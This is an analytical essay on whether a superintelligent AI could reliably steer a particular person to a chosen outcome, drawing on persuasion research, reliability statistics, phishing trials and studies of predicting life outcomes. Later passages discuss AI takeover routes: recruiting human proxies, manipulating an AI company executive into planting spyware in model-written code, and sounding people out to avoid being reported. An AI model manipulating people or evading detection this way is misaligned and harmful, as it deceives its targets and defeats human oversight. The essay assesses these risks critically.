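# Could any agent, including a superintelligence, reliably steer a human to a chosen outcome?

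## What it would mean to control a person reliably

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent agent could make a person do what it wants. Most of the dispute concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including understanding people. They often conflate two claims. The first is that such an agent could influence people more than any human can. The second, which is much stronger, is that it could pick a particular person and a particular outcome, and get that person to that outcome almost without fail.

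Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself, because words do not work that way. His scepticism does not depend on machines being kind. In a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

The opposite view appears in *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong. On this view, an AI could find out each person's deepest secrets, fears and desires, and work out what would make that person give in. It would not have to convince them that the act was good, only to get them to do it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI systems, posted on 19 October 2026 that many people will get "one-shotted", a gaming term for being beaten by a single attack, by super-persuasive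 superintelligences and that he might be one of them. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026), Musk offered no evidence and did not explain what being one-shotted would involve.

Caplan and Musk could both be right, because they are discussing different things. Caplan is discussing whether ten words could make one man kill himself, while Musk is discussing influence over a great many people, without specifying an outcome.

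### Kinds of influence

Steering, the broadest term in this section, means acting on a person (the target) by any means so that they reach an outcome the agent chose in advance. Suppose an agent wants a night guard to unlock a door. It could truthfully tell him there is a fire inside, set off a false alarm, pay him, or threaten his family. All four count as steering if he unlocks the door, but they work on different parts of his situation.

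Persuasion changes what someone believes or does through communication, whether the reasons are good or bad. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Rational persuasion instead uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. Deception, which the report defines as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal, is one form of manipulation. Warning people of a real fire is rational persuasion, while raising a false alarm to make them leave is manipulation by deception.

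Bribes and threats need not involve any false belief. An incentive changes what the target stands to gain, and coercion uses threats or force to deter refusal or make it impossible. The glossary defines human autonomy as the capacity to form and act on one's own beliefs, values and goals without undue influence, together with the possession of meaningful options. Manipulation damages that capacity but leaves the options in place, while coercion removes them.

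The border between manipulation and legitimate influence is contentious, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind tests for a narrower notion, which King (2026) describes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* as the ability to alter human thought and behaviour in negative and deceptive ways. Where the border lies matters a great deal for ethics and regulation. It matters less for whether control is possible, because that depends on whether the person does what the agent intended, whichever kind of influence the agent used.

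Some writers use a stricter definition of superintelligence than the one above. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, told the interviewer Yascha Mounk that he means an AI better than the best human at every mental task. Even on that definition, it is an open question how much such superiority would add to an agent's power over someone else's choices.

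### Five choices that change the question

Steering a particular person is harder than finding someone who can be steered. Confidence tricksters skip wary people and pursue whoever responds. A method that works on one person in a hundred will almost certainly work on someone in a crowd of a thousand, but it has only a 1% chance of working on an individual someone else has picked. Evidence that a method works on some people is therefore weak evidence that it would work on any particular person.

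How far the outcome is from what the person is already inclined to do matters at least as much. Selling a car to someone who does not want one is a different kind of task from selling one to someone who came to buy, and perhaps close to impossible. Extra skill at selling to willing buyers may not carry over to unwilling ones. A superintelligence could surely convince an adult in five minutes that two and two make four, but this does not mean it could convince the same adult to kill a grandparent.

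The number of attempts also matters. An agent that needs the door open only once, and loses nothing if the guard refuses, can try on every shift for a year. If the first refusal triggers an alarm, it has one chance. An agent that needs the guard to obey every night is even worse off, because the chance of at least one refusal grows with each night.

The channel is the means by which the agent observes and affects the target, such as text, voice, money, or control of the surroundings. An agent restricted to five hundred words may be like a chess program that is far stronger than any human but loses to a mediocre player because it may use only half its pieces. Much of what people call persuasion between humans is also exchange. Employers offer money and standing, and friends offer company and will be hurt by a refusal. A text-only system has less to offer, and its target can close the laptop.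 These limits loosen once a system can act in the world. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI agents able to buy things and contact third parties could order presents for their targets or blackmail them, adding incentives and coercion to conversation.

The last choice is how long the agent has to influence the target. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, treats short interactions separately from long exposure. It argues that an untrusted party should have no easy way to manipulate someone in a short interaction, because people whom any stranger could easily manipulate would have fared badly during evolution. This argument is weakest when the target has come to trust the agent, and trust can grow over months. It also concerns the manipulators our ancestors met, and the essay allows that progress in generating text and video could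 make short interactions far more persuasive. According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues, recent research suggests that people find AI content more persuasive when they interact with a system for longer and in more personal ways.

Caplan's example takes the hardest version of each of these choices. The agent must get a named man to do something about as far from his wishes as any act could be, in a single attempt, with ten words of text and a few seconds. Caplan is very likely right about that case, but it doesn't settle whether an agent with a year of daily conversation and a bank account could achieve something more modest, such as getting someone to change jobs.

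### How strong persuasion might become

Superpersuasion means persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans, but not necessarily success with everyone. One scale from the AI safety forums has five levels, ranging from a poor salesman to a puppeteer, with the fourth level split into two parts.

At the *subhuman* level, an AI persuades less well than a reasonably good salesman or someone in the target's personal life. The ladder's author thinks AI has already reached this level. At the *ordinary human* level, it would match the best salesman at the local dealership. A machine can train heavily in persuasion, whereas most people devote perhaps one per cent of their time to it, but a machine on its own has no money, status or company to give. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, has since reported trials in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans, which puts them past this level in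 written conversation at least.

At the much stronger *charismatic leader* level, the AI could give a person entirely different aims from those they would otherwise have had, as Hitler, Rasputin and Steve Jobs did with some of the people around them. Humans have done this, so it is possible in some form, but it is unclear how much of their success came from skill. Rasputin gained his hold on the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and because the Tsarina was foreign-born and isolated. Other people at court saw what was happening and murdered him. If such persuaders succeeded mostly because of their situation, an agent could not reproduce their success at will with a target of its choosing.

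The next level up is *hypnotic*, where an AI's effects are much stronger than those of the most persuasive humans but still limited. An AI could reach this level by doing what a charismatic leader does, but for very many people at once and with the appeal tailored to each. The main doubt is whether people differ enough for individual tailoring to work better than a hundred or so well-chosen profiles. The AI could also be hypnotic in the full sense, getting people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible or spooky.

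The strongest level is *arbitrary behavioural control*, in which an AI could make a noise like an old modem to move a listener's arm an inch to the left, and another to make the listener pick up an axe. The case for this level starts from the plausible premise that, for any action a body can perform, some brain state would produce it. People have also built harmless-looking inputs that force a chosen output from an artificial neural network whose internal numbers they know. But the AI would still have to work out which brain state it needed and then produce that state through the eyes and ears alone. The brain may be too chaotic for that, or require too much computation to simulate, and a conversation may carry too little information in either direction.

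The ladder's author guesses that the scale-based version of the hypnotic level is possible, but would be surprised if anything above it were, and very surprised if arbitrary control were. These are one person's untested judgements, but they show how much a sceptic about total control can concede.

Others expect persuasion to have a lower limit. Talent makes very little difference in noughts and crosses but a large one in chess. It tends to matter most where rules are clear and feedback is clean, whereas persuasion takes place in noisy social settings against people who push back. A contributor to *slightly super persuasion will do*, another LessWrong page, adds that persuasion has affected reproductive success for a very long time, so evolution has probably optimised the human mind for it far more than for mathematics. On that view, superhuman mathematics should arrive long before superhuman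 persuasion. The contributor was unsure of this because language models already seemed fairly persuasive, and the trials that Clark reports strengthen that doubt.

The argument from ceilings has a decent reply. One person is open to a certain kind of salesman, another to a preacher, and a third to a politician who seems to share her opinions. Although each of these persuaders fails with most people, most people are susceptible to someone. An agent that could play all these roles, and knew which to play for each person, would be more persuasive than any individual human without inventing new techniques. I see no gap in this argument for superpersuasion.

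This argument for superpersuasion is hard to fault. It gives much less support to reliable control, because it covers only "most people", and reliable control would have to work on any person the agent chose.

### Six sigma

The ladder ranks how far an agent can move people, but not how reliably. Manufacturers have a scale for reliability.

Six sigma began in the 1980s at Motorola, the American electronics company. Emory University's *Creation of Six Sigma* describes how, during a period of fierce global competition, the engineer Bill Smith recognised that even minor defects could cause large costs over time. Smith built on the work of Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of statistical quality control. According to Purdue University, Smith set a much more specific threshold, measured in defects per million opportunities for a defect to occur.

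Sigma is the symbol for the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter around their mean. A machine that cuts metal rods runs at six sigma if the shortest and longest lengths the customer accepts are each six standard deviations from the mean length. If the lengths follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two rods in a billion will fall outside those limits, the rate that GIGAcalculator, a site of statistical tools, gives for a true six sigma process.

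The conventional figure, 3.4 per million, is some 1,700 times higher. Weltman and Swink (2015), in *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction*, trace the difference to an assumption that Smith and a team of Motorola managers made. Machines wear and settings slip, so they allowed the mean to drift by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. After such a drift one limit is only 4.5 standard deviations away and the other is 7.5. For a process at sigma level *k*, the share of failures is

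Φ(−(*k* − 1.5)) + Φ(−(*k* + 1.5)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. At two sigma the terms are 0.30854 and 0.00023, which makes 308,770 failures per million. At six sigma the second term is negligible and the first is 3.4 per million. The drifted figures below come from the corrected table by Weltman and Swink; the undrifted ones follow from the same curve with the mean left in place.

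| Sigma level | Failures per million, with drift | Success rate, with drift | Failures per million, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 697,672 | 30.2% | 317,311 |
| 2 | 308,770 | 69.1% | 45,500 |
| 3 | 66,811 | 93.3% | 2,700 |
| 4 | 6,210 | 99.4% | 63 |
| 5 | 233 | 99.98% | 0.57 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 99.9997% | 0.002 |

Only six sigma's failure rate applies to people. Each attempt to steer someone counts as an opportunity, and each attempt that doesn't produce the chosen outcome counts as a defect. Nothing suggests that human choices follow a bell curve, and Weltman and Swink warn that even factory processes may not, and that their real drift may differ from 1.5 standard deviations. The scale is still useful for comparison. An agent that succeeded with 99 targets out of 100 would strike most observers as having something like mind control, but it would fail 10,000 times per million attempts. That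 is about 2,900 times the six sigma failure rate, and it puts the agent's performance a little below four sigma.

A rate this low is also very hard to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures occur no more than 3.4 times per million, an experimenter would need roughly 880,000 independent attempts without a failure. Nobody can run that many on one person, and the attempts would not be independent because the person would remember earlier ones. A claim of six sigma control over an individual therefore has to rest on results from similar people, or on a model of that individual accurate enough to replace the trials.

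### Average effects and success rates

Persuasion experiments usually report an average effect rather than a success rate. The average effect is the mean difference between people who received an influence and comparable people who did not. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the target reaches the chosen outcome. The two are easily confused, and no general formula converts one into the other.

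Suppose a thousand people rate their willingness to sign a petition from 0 to 100. Everyone starts at 40, and a person signs at 60 or above. One message moves every reader up by 5 points, to 45. Another moves a hundred readers up by 50 points, to 90, and leaves the other nine hundred where they were. Both have an average effect of 5 points, but nobody signs after the first message, and a hundred people sign after the second, a success rate of 10 per cent. If everyone started at 57 instead, the first message would move all thousand people past 60, a success rate of 100 per cent.

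So an average doesn't show how the movement is spread across people or how close each of them already was to acting, and both matter for control. Bengio and colleagues tabulate seven experiments on AI influence with effects of 9 to 40 percentage points, on measures ranging from agreement with a policy to errors in a task. These results are good evidence that AI systems influence people, but they don't measure how often a system could bring a given person to a given outcome.

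A high success rate can also mislead. If 95 per cent of people who receive a reminder renew their library card, and so do 94 per cent of those who receive nothing, the reminder has raised renewals by only one percentage point. An agent that chooses its own outcomes can look powerful by choosing what people were going to do anyway. In a fairer test, an experimenter would choose the person and then toss a coin to decide which of two opposite outcomes the agent must bring about. An agent with no influence would succeed half the time, however well it could predict the person's behaviour. One with six sigma control would fail about three times in a million, whichever way the coin fell.

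## How failures add up over steps, attempts and people

A success rate describes one attempt, but most plans need more than one thing to go right. To get the night guard to open the door, an agent may have to start a conversation, win his trust, learn his shifts and then ask. If every step has to work, and each works with probability *p* regardless of the others, a plan with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

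| Success rate per step | Chance that 20 steps all succeed | Steps until the chance falls to a half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |
| Six sigma | 99.99% | about 204,000 |

Near-perfect reliability at each step matters much more in long plans than in short ones. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a three-step plan 97% of the time, which would be good enough for most schemers. For a whole twenty-step plan to reach six sigma, each step could fail only about once in six million attempts. These figures assume that one failure ends the plan, which may not be true if the agent can notice and repair failures.

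AI agents also become less reliable as tasks get longer, though the measurements come from software tasks, not dealings with people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) graded tasks by how long they take a human. The tasks that an agent could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those it could complete half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that this is because a long task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. In his model, an agent's success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, the agent's half-life. The model predicts an 80% length about a third of the 50% length, a slightly smaller gap than the measured one. If it also held for very short tasks, an agent with a half-life of eight hours would reach six sigma reliability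 only on tasks that take a human about a seventh of a second. Nobody knows whether it holds that far, since Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even 95% reliability with the tasks they had.

Ord later concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the success curve cannot establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Even if each task had its own fixed failure rate, the agent would tend to fail the hard ones early, and the overall failure rate would fall because the remaining tasks were easier. The same problem could arise when an agent tries to steer many people. If refusals grow rarer after the tenth step, the agent may be winning people over, or the most stubborn people may already have dropped out.

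Such differences between people can raise a plan's overall success rate. If the same 5 people in every 100 refuse at each step and the other 95 never refuse, a twenty-step plan with 95% success at each step works on 95% of people, instead of the 36% expected if refusals were independent. If a different 5 refuse each time, it works on nobody. At six sigma, or 3.4 failures per million at each step, the pattern barely matters, because the plan's failure rate cannot exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates, 68 per million.

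### Trying again

An agent that loses nothing when refused can ask again. The chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At 30% a try, ten tries give about 97%, and 36 tries reach six sigma. If this calculation held for real persuasion, any mediocre persuader with enough patience could control anybody, which is a good reason to distrust it.

Attempts on the same person can't be assumed to be independent. Suppose the agent can't move 5% of people, whatever it does, and each attempt works on the others 30% of the time. However many times the agent tries, its chance of moving a randomly chosen person can't exceed 95%. Each failure also makes it more likely that the target is someone it can't move. After ten failures, that probability has risen from 5% to about 65%, and the next attempt has roughly a 10% chance of working. For retries to reach six sigma, the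 share of people the agent can't move would have to be below 3.4 per million, or about 27,000 people in a world of eight billion.

This happens even if nobody is completely immovable. Whenever some people are harder to move than others, the easier ones tend to be moved first, so retries succeed with fewer of the rest than the average rate suggests. Failures cluster in AI agents too. According to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, repeated runs of an agent on the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

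Many organisations have in effect run this experiment on their own staff by sending harmless imitations of phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied a company that sent eight of these imitations to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails. If the attempts had been independent at that rate, at least 37% of the staff would have clicked at least once, but the actual figure was 32%. Part of the gap arose because the company put warnings on the emails of two-thirds of the participants, but even allowing for that, independence predicts at least 35%.

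Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 staff at a Californian healthcare organisation. In the first month 9.7% clicked, and after eight months 56% had done so at least once, somewhat below the roughly 64% expected if each try were independent. Independence is therefore a reasonable approximation for a few tries at something as easy as a click, and Ho and colleagues reasonably infer that a patient attacker could fool a large fraction of an organisation. Success also depended on the email's subject, with 1.8% of readers falling for one about a password and 30.8% for one about holiday policy.

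The gap is wider for group pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, confederates of the experimenter gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant spoke. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such results, puts average conformity at about 32% per trial, yet roughly a quarter of participants never conformed. In a replication, *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) found a rate of 33% over six such trials. If the trials were independent, about nine in ten people would have conformed at least once in six trials at that rate.

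An attempt can also change the person it targets. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of phishing drills with more than 1,300 employees, in which about 70% of those who fell for an email once did not do so again. This need not mean they learned from it, because when few people fall for any given email, most who fall for one will not fall for another anyway. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked did so only once, even though the training page seems to have made people more likely to click again.

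There is better evidence that a try can alert other people. In the same trial, employees reported about 9% of the simulated emails to the IT department, more than they clicked on, so an attacker writing to them one by one would usually have been reported before anyone clicked. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes. These were bulk emails in a company with a reporting button, and a tailored conversation might arouse less suspicion, but even a small risk of alarm limits how much retrying can help. Suppose a try works 30% of the time, and each failure has a one in ten chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. Each try then leads to success (30%), an alarm (7%) or another try (63%). Even if it never gives up, the agent succeeds in only 30 cases out of 37, or 81%. It would reach six sigma only if no more than about 1.5 in a million failures raised an alarm.

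### What it would take to prove such a rate

The 880,000 flawless attempts needed to support a six sigma claim come from a short calculation. If an agent's failure rate is *p*, the chance that it succeeds in all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if an agent succeeds in all *n* attempts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

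In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths to use this "rule of three", which they took from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They warned that a complication that has not yet happened may still happen. A single failure raises the number of attempts required from 880,000 to about 1.4 million.

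A hypnotist who has succeeded with 300 people and never failed has shown only that he fails with fewer than one person in a hundred, and only if those people were a fair sample. If he chose them for their suggestibility, he has shown less. Even if all 117,864 emails in the study by Lain and colleagues had worked, the result would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 25 per million. The eight emails sent to each person were not independent tries, so it would be safer to count the 14,733 people, which raises that limit to about 200 per million.

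An AI system that talks to millions of people could collect enough trials to show that it steers people reliably, which no hypnotist can. It would have to succeed in nearly every trial, and the result would apply only to similar people and the same request.

Engineers usually establish such rates by combining parts that fail independently, rather than by testing whole machines. If two brakes each fail once in a thousand stops, independently of each other, both will fail on the same stop about once in a million. An agent could try something similar by offering a bribe when a plea fails. But the two failures may not be independent, because a person who refuses the plea out of distrust for the agent may well refuse the bribe for the same reason.

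### Someone, or a named person

An agent that does not need anyone in particular escapes most of these difficulties. *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could still take power. It would choose several human proxies, back those who made progress and drop the rest. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could wait for one too. AI companies can already reach almost a billion people through their chat interfaces.

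Simple arithmetic supports this argument. If one person in 100,000 would agree to help, approaching a billion people would yield 10,000 helpers. If people decide independently, an agent would need to approach only about 1.3 million of them to meet the six sigma standard for getting at least one helper.

The agent's chance of success depends on how many people would serve its purpose. The next table gives the chance that at least one of them agrees, again assuming they decide independently.

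| People who would do | 1% chance with each | 10% chance with each | 30% chance with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The essay grew out of a debate in which the author's opponent reasonably objected that a society can't be taken over as suddenly as hacked software, because people notice strange events, adapt and push back. In terms of the table, this means their decisions are not independent. If there is a 10% chance that a scandal ends the whole campaign before anyone agrees, no number of contacts can raise the chance of success above 90%.

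The author replies that revolutions are common, that people can engineer them to some degree, and that dictators have held power for life, but concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. I think this reply shows that an agent could gain power this way if it could survive its failures and did not mind which country or proxy it succeeded with, but not that it could count on gaining power. The author also points to some chatbot users who have wrecked their lives under a chatbot's influence. This evidence is weaker still, because nobody chose those users or those outcomes in advance.

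The essay also describes a faster route, through the head of a leading AI company. Whoever controlled such a company could slip spyware into the code that its models write for customers everywhere. This route needs one of a few named people, so the agent can't improve its odds by trying many. The essay predicts that these executives would be easier targets than most, because they already believe in good outcomes from AI and are biased towards what they helped to make. That may be true, but it is a guess, since nobody has tested it on them. With five candidates, the agent would succeed 83% of the time if it had a 30% chance with each, and 5% of the time if it had a 1% chance with each. Both figures are too high, because the first executive to report the approach would warn the other four and might have the system shut down. In practice, the agent would need to succeed the first time.

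Secrecy also gets harder to keep as the agent approaches more people. If it approaches 1.3 million people and wants a 99% chance that none of them reports it, each person can have no more than about a one in 130 million chance of reporting it. Like a recruiter of spies, the agent could reduce this problem by sounding people out in innocent conversation and making its real request only to the few who seemed ready for it, so that most people would have nothing to report.

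That kind of sifting is useless when the agent needs a favorable ruling from one particular judge, or help from the only guard with a key. If that person turns out to be unsuitable, the agent has nobody else to try. Its chance of success depends partly on how well it can predict what that person will do.

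## How well one person's behaviour can be predicted

An agent that needs a particular guard to open a door would benefit from predicting how he will respond to anything it might say. Its prediction can be wrong because it reasons poorly from what it knows about him, or because it doesn't know enough to determine what he will do. More intelligence would help a great deal with poor reasoning but much less with missing information.

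### Learning error and irreducible error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these two kinds of error by considering people who look identical to the forecaster. Let *X* be everything the forecaster knows about a person, *Y* the outcome, expressed as a number, and *f*(*X*) the forecast. Then

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²],

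where E stands for an average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. The left side is the average squared error of the forecasts. The first term on the right, the irreducible error, measures how much outcomes differ among people with the same *X*. The other term, the learning error, measures how far the forecast lies from the average outcome for those people.

Suppose an agent forecasts how many minutes late a guard will arrive. Two guards have identical records, but one arrives on time and the other 20 minutes late. The best forecast for both is the average, 10 minutes, which gives a squared error of 100 each time. An agent that forecasts 13 minutes has squared errors of 169 and 49, which average 109. The extra 9 is learning error, which a better agent could remove. No agent could reduce the other 100 without information beyond those records that distinguishes the two guards, such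 as which of them has an unreliable car.

The prediction ceiling is the highest accuracy that any model could reach from a given set of information. Suppose 70% of guards with a certain record would open the door after a certain plea, and nothing in the record distinguishes them from the other 30%. The best forecast for each guard is that he will open it, and that forecast is right 70% of the time. A superintelligence with the same information would do no better. The ceiling depends on the information, so it can rise for the same guard when the agent learns more.

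The upper limit on how well a person's behaviour can be predicted is hard to measure directly, because with enough detail no two people have the same record. A practical benchmark is the person's own consistency, which researchers measure by asking the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, and counting how often the answers match. A model is doing very well if its predictions match a person's answers as often as the person's two sets of answers match each other.

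Predictions can be more accurate than this benchmark. If someone answers yes with probability *q* on each occasion, independently, the two answers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². At *q* = 90% that is 82%, yet a model that always forecast yes would be right 90% of the time. Measured consistency also rises when people remember their earlier answers and falls when they change their minds, even if a well-informed observer could have predicted the change.

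### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well many competing methods could predict life outcomes from rich data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, who report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), invited researchers to predict six outcomes for families in large American cities who had a child around 2000. Social scientists had surveyed the families at the birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine. They had also interviewed teachers, visited homes and given the children psychological tests. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each.

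The outcomes came from a further survey when the child was 15. They were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams received these outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. Many of the 160 teams that made valid submissions used machine learning.

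The organisers scored each submission by its squared error on families it had not seen:

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of guessing the training average for everyone).

Perfect forecasts score 1, and forecasts no better than guessing the average for every family score 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was only about a tenth smaller than it would have been from guessing the average. At 0.05, it was less than 3% smaller.

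Thousands of variables and complex methods added little to a much simpler model. The organisers' benchmark used four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. It did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others.

An ordinary accuracy figure would have made the results look much better. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. A model that forecast "no eviction" for everyone would be right about 94% of the time without identifying any of the evicted families. Salganik and colleagues found that the large errors were, as one would expect, among families who did experience the event being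 predicted. The same problem arises in predicting any unusual act, and a steering agent will often want unusual acts.

The teams' forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams tended to have trouble with the same families. This suggests that a better method would not have helped much with the same data, but it doesn't prove it, because every team had learned from the same sample and might have missed the same patterns. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

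Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. They interviewed 73 people and deliberately included many children whose grades had been far above or below the best model's forecast. The model had forecast a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. Charles attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. These events happened after the survey at age nine, so it could not have recorded them.

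The survey missed other facts that already existed at the time, or recorded them crudely. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour used to get Lola ready for school every morning, and Lola's grades were well above the forecast. Another girl, Hennessey, had said in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The forecast for Hennessey's grades was 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

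The lead interviewers did not know the child's forecast or actual grades, which reduced the risk of leading questions. But families can usually find a reason for something that has already happened. Many teenagers play video games in basements without failing at school, so knowing about the basement might have improved the forecast for Charles less than his story suggests.

The number of variables also caused learning error. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A forecaster must therefore guess which variables matter and how they combine. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even a model limited to 1,000 variables and their pairs would have 500,500 quantities to estimate, but the teams had grades for only 2,121 children.

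These results are strong evidence against long-range plans that rely on knowing how a life will unfold, but much weaker evidence against predicting the next conversation. An agent in daily contact with Charles would have noticed the basement within days, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that forecasts over a very short period, such as a day, may be exceptions to the general pattern.

### Predicting where people will be

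People's movements are much easier to predict than their grades six years later. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) analysed three months of phone records from 45,000 frequent callers, which showed the mast nearest to the caller at each call. The researchers measured each person's entropy, the average amount of new information, in bits, gained by learning where the person is in a given hour. A typical person who moved at random among their usual places would have an entropy of about 6 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice among 64 equally likely locations. Accounting for the order and timing of past visits reduced the figure to 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two locations.

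A result from information theory called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a prediction ceiling. For a person with entropy *S* who moves among *N* places, the ceiling *P* satisfies

*S* = −*P* log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*) + (1 − *P*) log₂(*N* − 1).

With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64, *P* is about 93%, and most of the 45,000 people were close to that value. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as those who stayed within ten.

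The 93% is an estimate of what some algorithm might achieve, and Song and colleagues did not build one that reached it. The estimate also required some extrapolation, because the records gave no location for a typical user in about 70% of hours. The simple rule of guessing the place where the person had most often been at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. Its accuracy was highest at night, at around 90%, and lowest when people were going to lunch or travelling home.

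Later work found lower limits. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites a limit of 81–85%, from researchers who accounted for which places a person could reach next. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used satellite positioning data from 604 people and found that limits above 90% mostly reflect people staying where they are from one time step to the next. Predictability fell to about 71% when they tried to predict the next place a person would go, rather than where the person would be in the next time interval.

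Trips to new places are even harder to predict. They make up 20–25% of destinations, according to research reviewed in *Predicting Next Useful Location With Context-Awareness* (2024), and *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* puts the accuracy of predicting them at 41% at best. The 7% of movement above the original ceiling is what can't be predicted from location history alone. The 2024 review goes too far in calling it random, because someone who could read the person's diary might predict some of it, such as a trip to a dentist's appointment.

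Routine behaviour is predictable because the forecaster has seen it many times, and because work, sleep and timetables keep it much the same from week to week. But an agent trying to steer someone usually wants them to depart from their routine. If a guard has kept a door shut on a thousand nights, that record is strong evidence that he will keep it shut tonight, but almost no evidence of what would make him open it.

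Even routine behaviour is far less predictable than six sigma requires, which is at most 3.4 errors per million. A forecaster at the 93% ceiling would be wrong 70,000 times per million. Fano's inequality allows the six sigma error rate among 64 places only if a person's entropy is below 0.0001 bits an hour, about one nine-thousandth of what Song and colleagues measured.

### Simulating a particular person

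Researchers have more recently used language models to predict people's choices and answers. Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training a language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the choices so far. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models psychologists built for particular tasks, and it still worked when researchers changed the story around a task.

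This is a considerable advance on having a separate model for each experiment. But many of the choices were small and repetitive, such as picking one of two slot machines over and over, and the model could draw on the participant's own earlier choices. Success at this kind of task is weak evidence that a model could predict how someone would respond if asked to break the rules at work.

To simulate individuals, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. Participants matched their own answers about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. The often-quoted figure of 85% is the first rate divided by the second, and is easy to misread as the share of answers the simulation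 got right. Simulations given only a person's demographic details scored 71% on the same adjusted scale, so the interviews helped, but much of the performance did not depend on them.

Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) set a harder test for digital twins, which simulate particular people using data about them. Their twins drew on each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The detailed personal data made the twins better at ranking people by score, but not much better at predicting a person's exact answer. Park's simulations probably did better partly because what people say about themselves in an interview is closer to their answers to survey questions about settled attitudes than to their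 responses in new experiments.

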